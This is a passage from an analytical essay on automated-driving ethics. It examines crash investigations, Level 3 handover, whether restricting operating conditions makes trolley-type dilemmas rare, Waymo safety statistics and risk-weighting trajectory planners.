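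The driver would have had to see the Honda and also recognise that it was stationary. At night, a stationary car looks much like a moving one until it begins to grow in the driver's view, and drivers do not expect anything to be standing still on an empty motorway. The NTSB still concluded that the driver had enough time to react. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the same Honda.

In Philadelphia, two cars had stopped in the left lane of a motorway, apparently because one had broken down and the other driver had pulled up to help. A Ford approached at 116 km/h through roadworks where the limit was 72 km/h. The stopped cars would have been in view for about five seconds, or less if a car that swerved around them blocked the view. The Ford's sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres. The system requested a collision warning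 in the last fifth of a second, but investigators could not establish whether it sounded.

According to the NTSB, the Philadelphia driver was drunk and probably using her phone. The car's camera recorded her eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A photograph from the same camera shows her holding a dark object in front of her, and the system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at something held up in front of it. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

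Ford had decided that above 105 km/h the cruise control should not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. The sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stationary cars, and sudden braking for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking remained available at higher speeds but required the highest level of confidence that the obstacle was real, and in Philadelphia the recorded level was zero. The owner's manual did not explain the limit on the cruise control.

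Whether a system can recognise in time what it cannot resolve depends on how its designers handle uncertainty. If it requests a takeover for every doubtful object, drivers will get many false alarms and may stop taking them seriously. But if it waits until it is sure, the request may come too late for anyone to use it. Uber made a similar trade-off when it suppressed braking for one second.

The Philadelphia crash also had the layout closest to a moral dilemma. One of the two men who died was standing beside the stopped cars and the other was getting out, while a fourth car was passing in the next lane. A driver who looked up very late might have had to choose between hitting the stopped cars and swerving into the passing one. But the Ford's driver did not react before the impact, and the software had not detected the obstacle in time to select a response. With a few more seconds' notice,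 braking would have been enough to avoid the crash.

NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending when the board announced its findings, according to the reporter David Shepardson. Ford said it would seriously consider the board's recommendations.

### The death on Interstate 80 in October 2026

A more recent crash may turn out to be different. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The driver told police that the car was in "full self-driving" mode, which still requires constant supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) gives the highway patrol's preliminary account, based on the car's dashboard video. The man walked from the right-hand shoulder into the path of the Tesla, which was travelling at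 about 113 km/h in the second lane. The car braked and veered left, but its right front corner hit him. A second vehicle appears to have hit him afterwards.

The patrol's account does not establish whether the driver or the software braked and steered, whether the car gave a warning, or when either first detected the man. The only evidence that the system was on is the driver's statement. A person needs two to three seconds to walk across a motorway lane, so the man was probably on the road for at least that long. In 2.5 seconds the Tesla would have covered about 78 metres, and it needed about 62 metres to stop under hard braking. Investigators still have to find out whether anyone could have seen him that early in the dark. They would also need to know whether anyone was in the lane to the left before the swerve could be called a choice between victims.

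A crash on the same motorway a week earlier fits the older pattern. The driver said he had fallen asleep with the system on before his Tesla hit a stopped police vehicle, according to UA.News' *Tesla in FSD mode fatally hits 71-year-old pedestrian in California*.

### What carries over to Level 3

These crashes do not show that Level 3 drivers would respond badly to a takeover request. Most of the drivers never received one in time, and they were neglecting to watch the road, a duty that Level 3 drivers do not have. A defender of Level 3 can even cite the crashes in its favour, because if people supervise reliable machines badly, as Bainbridge argued, it may be safer to make the system responsible for detecting hazards instead. Under Regulation 157, a car that ran into a stationary Honda in its lane would have failed a basic requirement, whatever its driver was doing.

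Late recognition is also a problem at Level 3, because no system can request a takeover for a hazard it has not recognised. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road may notice a hazard the sensors have missed, but a Level 3 driver reading a book would not. She therefore depends on the system even more than the Tempe operator was supposed to.

There is too little crash data from approved Level 3 systems to test this directly, because few customers bought the European systems and the Chinese permits are less than a year old. Even if drivers had responded to a thousand urgent takeover requests without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash in about 330 requests, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

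The evidence suggests that people died in these crashes because the system recognised a hazard late or not at all, and usually because the human was not looking either. None of the completed investigations described here found that a driver or a system had chosen between victims. This somewhat supports the premise that dilemmas are rare, but the late and missed hazards count against the premise that the car will recognise trouble early enough to hand over control.

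### Crash files leave out the handovers that worked

All of this evidence comes from crashes, so it cannot show how often handover fails. Investigators recorded one uneventful handover in the Tempe car, but only because the same trip ended in a death. About 19 minutes before the collision, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later and switched the system back on after another ten seconds.

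Crash files don't show how often takeovers fail, because they leave out the successful ones. A thousand crashes after failed takeovers in a year could mean that one takeover in a hundred failed, if drivers took over a hundred thousand times, or one in ten thousand, if they took over ten million times. Wang and Zhou's recordings of Level 2 takeovers come closer to showing the failure rate because they include ordinary handovers, but those drivers were supposed to be supervising the car.

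Crash files also overrepresent inattentive drivers, because a driver who notices the stopped car and brakes does not appear in them. In NHTSA's sample, 82 per cent of drivers braked late or not at all, but this is weak evidence of how most Autopilot users behave. Successful choices between harms could be missing for the same reason. Uber's records from before the Tempe crash include a case in which an oncoming vehicle entered the car's lane and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator arguably made a good decision, and the case is on file only because a car was damaged.

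Even the record of failures is incomplete. In most cases, Tesla's cars automatically report a crash only if an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The module meant to record the San Antonio car's sensor data saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power.

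No US federal rule requires cars to record such data from driver-assistance systems, and the board has asked NHTSA to introduce one. If manufacturers published the takeover-request logs that Regulation 157 requires, together with the outcomes, researchers could count the handovers that went well.

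## Whether restricting where and when a car drives itself makes moral dilemmas rare

The lack of moral dilemmas in the crash investigations could be due to luck or to a dilemma needing several things to happen at once. Defenders of the proposal take the second view and argue that designers can pick an operational design domain in which those things hardly ever coincide.

### What a moral dilemma needs

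A car's software has to choose between victims only if three conditions hold together:

1. A collision is unavoidable.
2. The car can still do at least two things, and they would harm different people.
3. The system knows enough about the likely outcomes to choose between them.

In the earlier example of the steel beam and the motorcyclist, the first condition fails if the beam lands far enough ahead for the car to stop, the second fails if the next lane is empty, and the third fails if spray hides the motorcyclist from the sensors. In that last case, the car may still hit him, but the software will not have chosen to hit him rather than endanger the passengers.

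Each restriction on the domain works against one or more of these conditions.

| Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|
| No pedestrians or cyclists | Leaves fewer people whom a swerving car could hit (condition 2) |
| A barrier against oncoming traffic | Prevents most head-on collisions (condition 1) and leaves fewer people to swerve into (condition 2) |
| Low speed | Shortens the stopping distance (condition 1) |
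| Good visibility | Lets the system see a hazard while the car can still stop (condition 1) |
| Long following distances | Leave room to stop if the vehicle ahead does (condition 1) |

UN Regulation 157 already imposes the first two. None of the restrictions removes the third condition, and good visibility makes it easier to meet, because the system can then detect more about the people it might hit.

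Low speed shortens the stopping distance and also affects whether a dilemma can arise. A car approaching a stationary obstacle faces a dilemma only if it is too close to stop but still far enough away to swerve. The table compares the stopping and swerving distances on a dry road, assuming the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared or move two metres sideways with the same acceleration.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve | Stretch where it can swerve but not stop |
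|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m | None |
| 60 km/h | 17.4 m | 11.8 m | 5.6 m (0.3 s) |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m | 28.6 m (1.0 s) |
| 130 km/h | 81.5 m | 25.5 m | 56.0 m (1.6 s) |

Below about 40 km/h, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop is also too close to swerve around it, so it has no choice to make. At higher speeds, there is a stretch of road in which the car can no longer stop but can still swerve. Regulators made this stretch about ten times as long when they raised the limit for automated lane keeping from 60 to 130 km/h. These figures are rough, and the true stretches are shorter because a real swerve takes time to build up, but they suggest that a traffic-jam system is much less likely to face a dilemma than a motorway system.

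The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks extreme situations distract from the hard questions of everyday driving, doubts that the first two conditions can hold together. As Keeling (2019) summarises the argument in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and a car moving fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have enough control to decide. Himmelreich adds that faults tend to occur together, so whatever has disabled the brakes may also have disabled the steering or the software. The figures in the table support him at low speeds but not at motorway speeds, where the car can still steer for a second or more after it is too late to stop. He says himself that the point depends on engineering facts he cannot settle.

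The experience of the self-driving car team at Alphabet's X division fits the argument. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the team, said in 2016 that they had never met a case where the car had to choose a victim. By then the cars had driven themselves for millions of miles, according to Techdirt. Chatham agreed that a car in a trolley problem has already gone wrong. If one did end up there, he thought, it should almost always brake hard, because the system detects objects directly ahead with the most certainty and can control braking more precisely than swerving.

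Carmakers and officials have taken similar positions. Daimler said it aimed to avoid dilemmas completely, for example through a "risk-avoiding operating strategy", according to the blog Ethics Alarms (2017). Germany's ethics commission held in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that designers should prevent dilemmas from arising. One of the report's 20 points is that designers and programmers should emphasise avoiding crashes altogether, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*.

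### Surprises inside the permitted conditions

Unusual things, such as loads falling from lorries, still happen on roads that meet every condition of the domain. A defender can reply that a proper following distance would prevent most collisions with fallen loads. If two vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h and can brake equally hard, and the system needs half a second to react, a gap of 14 metres is enough. With a gap of 62 metres, the car can stop even if the lorry ahead stops dead. A fallen load usually keeps sliding forward, which leaves the car more room to stop. But following distance doesn't help when a load falls from a lorry in the next lane as the car draws level.

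People also turn up on roads where they are not allowed, like the man who died on Interstate 80. If somebody steps out from behind a broken-down van 15 metres ahead, a car with the same half-second delay can stop in time only if it is travelling at 43 km/h or less. A careful designer could make the car change lanes or slow down whenever it passes a stopped vehicle, but slowing to 43 km/h on a motorway risks a crash from behind.

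The Autopian raises the same difficulty after a driverless taxi hit a child it could not see. The child was all right. The article discusses whether the car should have gone even slower or honked every 20 feet, and where the balance lies between safety and acceptable behaviour. Cars that had already passed the child could have warned the taxi, but the communications network needed for this does not exist.

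Other drivers are harder to design around because the car has no control over them. An article from the World Economic Forum describes a dilemma with no pedestrians and no oncoming traffic. A lorry has been tailgating the car for a mile, so the car cannot brake hard and must swerve. A sport-utility vehicle on the left would probably withstand the impact, but a saloon car on the right might not. Patrick Lin comments that somebody has to think about such decisions or program them in advance.

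Over a mile, however, a car has plenty of time to react. If it notices a lorry close behind, it can drop back from the vehicle in front so that it never has to brake hard, or it can let the lorry pass. Lin's case remains a dilemma only if the lorry has just closed in.

Keeling cites a case from Noah Goodall in which a bus on a two-lane bridge swerves into the car's lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. A barrier between the two directions of traffic prevents this, except when somebody drives the wrong way or a lorry breaks through.

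The replies are mostly good. They imply that in a well-chosen domain a single surprise seldom causes a dilemma, and that two are usually needed at once, such as a fallen load and an occupied lane. Such coincidences are rarer than single surprises, but no restriction rules them out.

### Leaving the permitted conditions suddenly or unnoticed

A car can also be well inside its domain at one moment and outside it the next. Suppose a car at 100 km/h enters a bank of fog in which its sensors reach only 30 metres. It can stop within that distance only from 66 km/h or less. Slowing to that speed at 4 metres per second squared takes about 2.4 seconds, so the car travels about 55 metres before it is slow enough to stop within the distance it can sense. Radar works better in fog than cameras do, and a weather service might warn the car in advance, so a good system would often avoid this.

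Two readers argued about fog in the comments below Techdirt's article. One, a former driving instructor, used to ask his classes whether it was better to slow down in thick fog, and risk a crash from behind, or to keep going and hope. His answer was to leave the motorway, stop somewhere and wait, or to set out before the fog forms. The other reader remembered driving at about 30 mph on an unfamiliar road between hedges, with faster cars coming up behind and no lay-by for five miles. A restricted domain is meant to keep a car out of such conditions, much as the instructor advised, but the other reader's story shows that this advice comes too late for a car already between two exits.

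Ice is worse because the car may not detect it. The system can use a thermometer to detect when ice is possible, but it can learn little about the tyres' grip until the car brakes, accelerates or turns. Once on ice, the car barely responds to its brakes or steering. A collision becomes more likely and the car has fewer ways to respond, so ice will cause many more crashes than dilemmas.

Sometimes the system fails to detect that the assumptions behind its design no longer hold, as Uber's test car did in Tempe. Roff points out that something completely new could confuse cars that learn from experience.

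Failures of this kind produce few dilemmas. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a stationary object does not meet the third condition, so it hits her without making any choice between her and anyone else. The worse a system perceives its surroundings, the fewer dilemmas its software will face, so a manufacturer that reports very few of them has not shown that its cars are safe.

### How many cases a rare dilemma would mean

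The expected number of dilemmas is the rate per mile multiplied by the number of miles driven. Suppose that once every 100 million miles an automated car meets an obstacle it cannot stop for, and that in a tenth of those cases the only way around it would endanger somebody else. That makes one dilemma per billion miles. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so if automated cars did all of that driving, there would be about 3,200 dilemmas a year.

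The risk to an individual would be tiny. Someone who travels 12,000 miles a year for fifty years, or 600,000 miles in total, would have roughly a one in 1,700 chance of ever being in a car that faces a dilemma. For a regulator or a large manufacturer, 3,200 cases a year would mean nearly nine every day.

Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* reports a similar calculation by Samuel Schwartz. He starts from an estimate of 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year and supposes one case per 12 billion miles, which still gives about 1,000 cases a year. His rate and the one above differ by a factor of twelve. Neither was measured, and nobody seems to have published a measured rate that would show which is closer.

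Restricting the domain lowers both numbers in the multiplication. It should reduce the rate per mile, and it certainly reduces the miles. If cars drove themselves for only 2 per cent of the American total, then even at one case per billion miles there would be about 64 cases a year. (People would drive the other 98 per cent, and would meet whatever dilemmas arose there.)

### What driverless mileage can and cannot show

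The largest published record of driving without a human at the wheel comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Chatham's project. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are Level 4 cars, so their record can't be used to judge handover, but it can be used to test whether a car that keeps to chosen conditions can stay out of trouble. The cars drive on city streets, with pedestrians and oncoming traffic, where dilemmas should be more common than on a motorway.

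Waymo sorts its crashes by type and severity and has no category for dilemmas. Even if no dilemmas occurred in *N* miles, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*N* per mile. This is because, if dilemmas occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3.

For 271.3 million miles, that limit is about 11 dilemmas per billion miles, or one every 90 million miles. At that rate, all American driving would produce about 35,000 dilemmas a year, which few people would call rare. Waymo could therefore have met none so far even if dilemmas were that common. If the true rate were one per billion miles, Waymo would have had a 76 per cent chance of meeting none.

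Chatham's evidence was much weaker. If his "millions" of miles were two million, the upper limit is 1.5 dilemmas per million miles, or 4.8 million a year across the country. His engineering argument about braking early may well be right, but he had too few miles to show that dilemmas were rare.

To bring the limit down to one per billion miles, Waymo would need three billion miles without a case. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at the end of March at just over 220 million, so the company added roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would need more than 13 years, though the fleet is growing. The result would apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars had driven.

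Waymo's crash record is much more informative than an assumed count of zero. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in those cities would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its cars had about three, or 95 per cent fewer. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. The table lists some of the crash types.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
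|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 |

The improvement is greatest at junctions and with pedestrians, where a car can do a lot to avoid a crash by slowing down and looking properly. It is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, many of which presumably happen when another driver hits the taxi from behind. A restricted domain and careful driving seem to remove most of the danger from the car itself but much less of the danger from other road users, who would also cause the remaining dilemmas.

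Waymo compiled these figures about its own cars, but it uses crash reports it must file with the federal safety agency, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. According to Quartz, analysts have also pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

The crash record also puts an upper limit on the number of dilemmas, which mileage alone cannot do. A dilemma in which every action open to the car harms somebody will normally appear in the crash files as an injury. At most about three of Waymo's crashes can have been dilemmas that ended in death or serious injury, and it may well be that none were. Investigators could find out by reading the files on those three crashes. This method would miss dilemmas in which, by luck, nobody was hurt. It would also miss crashes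 in which Waymo's own car was not touched, such as when it swerves and makes two other vehicles collide, because Waymo's comparison excludes them. It would still be a better way to estimate how often dilemmas occur than waiting for the cars to drive three billion miles.

### Whether trolley cases matter if they never happen

Some people think philosophers should stop discussing dilemmas because they are rare. Keeling calls this the *Not Going to Happen Argument*. Its first premise is that trolley cases bear on what morality requires when somebody must be harmed and the only question is who. Its second premise is that automated cars will not encounter situations like that. The conclusion is that trolley cases are irrelevant to how we should design the cars.

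The usual reply is a realistic case, such as the bus on the bridge. Keeling instead grants that trolley cases will never happen and argues that the conclusion still does not follow. The argument also needs the premise that a type of case is relevant to design only if cars will actually meet it, which he thinks is false. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law. No gas is ideal, but the law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases, because the complications it leaves out often make little difference. Similarly, an idealised case can show which features of an action matter morally.

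Keeling's own example concerns the claim that a car should simply minimise harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will slide into the crowd and kill several people, but the car can save them by accelerating into him, which would kill him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If he is right, it matters whether the car does the harm or merely allows it, as well as how much harm there is. An engineer can learn this from the example without expecting the situation to occur on the road.

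Keeling's argument seems right, but it defends trolley cases only as a way of testing principles. Most engineers who dismiss these cases object instead that they have more urgent things to program, and they could accept Keeling's argument and still spend the whole budget on better brakes.

Roff objects that trolley cases misdescribe how the software works. She expects automated cars to use a method called a *partially observed Markov decision process*. The car cannot see everything, so it assigns probabilities to possible states of the world. It picks an action, observes what happens, updates the probabilities and picks again. During training it receives rewards for good results and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. A car approaching a parked van might put the chance of a child behind it at 2 per cent, slow down, get a better view and revise the figure, without ever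 facing a single choice between two known outcomes.

She adds that to prepare such a car for dilemmas, someone would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of simulated ones and specify the right answer to each. Philosophers disagree about the right answers, and they cannot be worked out mathematically.

Her description supports the defenders of the restricted domain, since a car that decides many times a second has many chances to avoid trouble. But a series of sensible decisions can still leave it with a beam 20 metres ahead and a motorcyclist alongside.

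Keeling also replies that uncertainty complicates the decision without removing the moral part of it. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, the car multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that braking for the beam will certainly injure the passengers, which counts as −10, and that swerving would injure a motorcyclist, if there is one, which counts as −50. If the sensors put the chance of a motorcyclist at 30 per cent, swerving scores −15 and the car should brake. At 10 per cent, swerving scores −5 and the car should swerve. Sensors can supply these probabilities, but somebody has to decide on the −10 and the −50, and Keeling thinks trolley cases can help with that.

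### Rare cases still need a design decision

A car that meets a dilemma will do something, even if nobody has planned for it. Chatham's answer, to brake hard, is already a rule for dilemmas, much like the limits that UN Regulation 157 puts on swerving. The rule is simple, predictable and usually safest, but someone still has to choose it. The German commission wanted designers to prevent dilemmas but evidently did not expect them to succeed every time. iMOVE Australia reports that the commission also said a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features. Himmelreich has doubts about trolley cases, but he does not rely on their being rare, and he accepts that even very rare cases will occur in the long run.

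Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise both sides of the debate. "Trolley optimists" work out the right answer to a trolley case and want the car to copy it. "Trolley pessimists" say that the cases are too artificial, or leave out uncertainty and legal liability. Basl and Behrends reply to the pessimists that a case can easily include uncertainty, such as a switch with only an 80 per cent chance of working. Against the optimists, they argue that programmers train the car through machine learning instead of writing out what it should do in each situation. Programmers show the car examples and mark some responses as good, much as one trains a dog, and training for one situation can change its behaviour in others.

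In one thought experiment, two programmers disagree about what to put in an automated car's training data. One wants to include many unavoidable accidents because it is important to get them right. The other wants to leave them out because the car will rarely meet one, and the extra training could make it worse at ordinary driving or even cause more accidents. Both want to save as many lives as possible. If the second programmer is right about the effects, both should agree to leave the accidents out, because the design as a whole would save more lives, even though the car might on rare occasions veer into a larger group of people to avoid a smaller one.

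That is a good argument against copying verdicts from trolley cases, and it also explains why the rate of dilemmas matters. Suppose a fleet covers all American driving and kills 4,000 people a year, and special training for dilemmas would save one life in every ten cases. At one dilemma per billion miles, the training saves 320 lives a year and is worthwhile unless it makes ordinary driving at least 8 per cent more deadly. At Schwartz's rate of one in 12 billion miles, it saves about 27, and making ordinary driving 0.7 per cent more deadly cancels the benefit. These numbers are invented, but the second programmer needs real ones to justify leaving the accidents out. If dilemmas are rare enough, the best policy may be to brake and do no special training, but the designers would still have reached that policy by weighing some people's lives against others'.

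## Moral choices that remain inside the permitted conditions

A rule to brake hard covers only the last seconds before a crash. During the rest of the trip, the software chooses a speed, a following distance and a position in the lane, and each choice slightly shifts the risk of a crash from some people to others. The system doesn't issue a takeover request for these choices, because it can handle them without difficulty. Handing control back to the driver in unusual situations therefore leaves these choices to the software.

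### How a car divides risk in ordinary traffic

Suppose an automated car with three passengers overtakes a cyclist on its right while a lorry drives alongside on its left. The more room it leaves the cyclist, the closer it comes to the lorry. The table gives invented figures for a million such passes. Harm runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is death. A collision with the cyclist does 80 points of harm to the cyclist and none to the passengers. A collision with the lorry does 40 points to each passenger and none to the lorry driver. Each person's risk is the number of collisions multiplied by the harm.

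| Room for the cyclist | Collisions with the cyclist | Collisions with the lorry | Cyclist's risk | Each passenger's risk | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 | 1 | 800 | 40 | 920 |
| 1.5 m | 4 | 2 | 320 | 80 | 560 |
| 2 m | 2 | 5 | 160 | 200 | 760 |

A program that minimises total expected harm leaves 1.5 metres. A program that protects the most exposed person leaves 2 metres, because nobody's risk is then higher than 200. Both calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on whether a large risk to one person matters more than smaller risks to several people that add up to more.

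The number of passengers also matters. With one passenger, the totals are 840, 400 and 360, so both programs leave the cyclist 2 metres. The first program therefore gives the cyclist less room when the car is full. A legal minimum, such as the 1.5 metres that Germany requires in towns, rules out the first row but allows either of the other two.

Over a billion passes, leaving cyclists 2 metres of space instead of 1.5 would prevent 2,000 collisions with cyclists and cause 3,000 with lorries. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) call this view of traffic a "statistical trolley": if the same situation occurs a million times, some collisions become unavoidable in the aggregate. They cite *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, in which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) address engineers who think a car only needs to avoid crashes. The software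 in such a car contains limits meant to prevent bad outcomes, but no moral principles. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that the car has no way to choose between kinds of harm when every path is likely to hurt somebody.

Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, considers whether a car should expose its own passengers to a small risk to spare other people an equal or greater one. Human drivers often do this without thinking, for example when they move towards the centre line to give a jogger more room. In Prospect's *driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Rahwan says that a car's lane position and the way it overtakes can shift risk between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians. A programmer has to choose explicitly how the car handles such matters, which human drivers settle by temperament.

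The choice also arises on motorways, where a Level 3 car should meet no cyclists. Krügel and Uhl describe a Google patent for a car that moves away from a lorry on one side even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. Over millions of miles, cars that did this would give lorry drivers slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without asking either group. (A patent does not show that any car on the road behaves this way.)

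Krügel and Uhl also asked 1,807 people in Germany where such a car should drive. Each participant saw one picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide it left or right. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted trend puts an empty self-driving car about 61 points from the fuller vehicle, compared with about 50 for the middle position. So participants were willing to accept more collisions if fewer people were likely to die in them.

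Those who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car chose much the same positions, although this raised their own risk. In earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, people had preferred to ride in a car that would always protect its passengers. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when facing a small risk than when facing certain death. Participants also had nothing real to lose, so the researchers recommend repeating the study with people who lose money when "their" car crashes.

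### Software that computes the trade-off

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an early attempt to build such choices into a working program. The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and predicts where other road users may go. For each path, it estimates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit. It distinguishes people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, but ignores age and gender. The planner picks the path with the best score and repeats the process at the next time step.

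Four principles determine the part of the cost that concerns risk.

| Principle | How it affects the cost of a path |
|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk (*B*) | Adds the average risk across all road users |
| Equality (*E*) | Adds the average difference between their risks |
| Priority for the worst-off (*M*) | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is |
| Responsibility (*R*) | Subtracts part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger |

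The total is *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*R*, where the weights *w* set how much each principle counts. In the cyclist example, counting every passenger separately, *B* favours 1.5 metres. *E* favours 2 metres, because the risks to the cyclist and the passengers are then nearly equal. *M* does not distinguish between the three positions, because a collision with the cyclist is possible and equally severe in all of them.

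*R* is probably the most contentious of the four. A pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule by running into the road would count somewhat less than one who crosses legally, but would always count for something. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. They acknowledge that the software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

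A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above this limit only if it has no acceptable alternative. In the example, the car might stay behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, which would make everyone safer and delay the passengers by a few seconds. Many everyday trade-offs disappear if the car waits. But somebody has to set the limit, and it can't be zero, because a car that waited whenever there was any risk would never move.

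Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some based on recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users could not react to the car, and gave the other ethical principles equal weight.

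The researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both risk-aware planners reduced risk for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk similar to that under the selfish planner and considerably reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The difference was less clear in the simulated accidents, where harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in their risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents.

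They do not recommend any particular weights or limit, and suggest that countries or even individuals may want different ones. Their program makes the trade-off explicit and easy to inspect, but someone must still decide how much equality should matter.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, build on this work by using the same kind of risk estimate to train a car by trial and error on recorded traffic with cyclists and pedestrians. High-risk moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training program replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report that their system reduces risk to road users more than the methods they compared it with, while still driving well.

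*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises Geisslinger's team for estimating everybody's risk from the automated car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes another driver through her blind spot and pulls in ahead of her. Its sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but she has not seen the car and cannot predict what it will do. Tolksdorf's planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move. The car may merge into a narrow gap if they can predict its move well, but otherwise it waits for a larger one.

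The team tested the planner in 683 simulated scenarios. When it balanced the car's risk against everyone else's, the car's risk rose by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with a selfish version, while the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A purely altruistic version produced the highest overall risk because it put so much of the risk on the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because there are almost no good models yet of what drivers expect from an automated car. The simulated drivers also did not react to the car. The percentages therefore show what the planner can do in principle and may not predict how many injuries it would prevent.

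### Stopping also shifts risk

An automated car that cannot continue and has no human to take over usually stops. Stopping can still involve a moral choice, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind, and moving it out of the way can also injure someone.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as an impact on the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after certain collisions to avoid blocking traffic, so the car moved off and dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

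Exponent, an engineering firm hired to examine the crash, found that one of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs, which the software detected briefly but did not track. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. This counts in favour of having a person in the car. Even a Level 3 driver who had been reading would probably have felt the impact and looked around before moving. But the driver would have helped by noticing what had happened, without having to choose between victims.

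In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after more kinds of collision. The old rule gave priority to clearing the road, which protects the people in the car and in the traffic behind. The new rule gives more weight to anyone who might be under or beside the car. The engineers had to choose a rule for cases where the car cannot identify what it has hit, and either rule puts someone at greater risk.

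#### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo, they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the workers could not keep up. Some cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights flashing and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. It later said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

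Waymo had added the confirmation check as a precaution. For one car at one junction, waiting for an answer is presumably safer than guessing, but many cars waiting at once delay people who never chose to ride in them, possibly including someone in an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department had already recorded more than fifty cases of driverless cars getting in its way by August 2023.

The power cut also provides some support for handing control back to a driver. A Level 3 car that was unsure about a dark traffic light could ask the person behind the wheel, who would be responsible only for that car. She could take as long as she needed while the car stood still.

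#### What remote assistance can and cannot do

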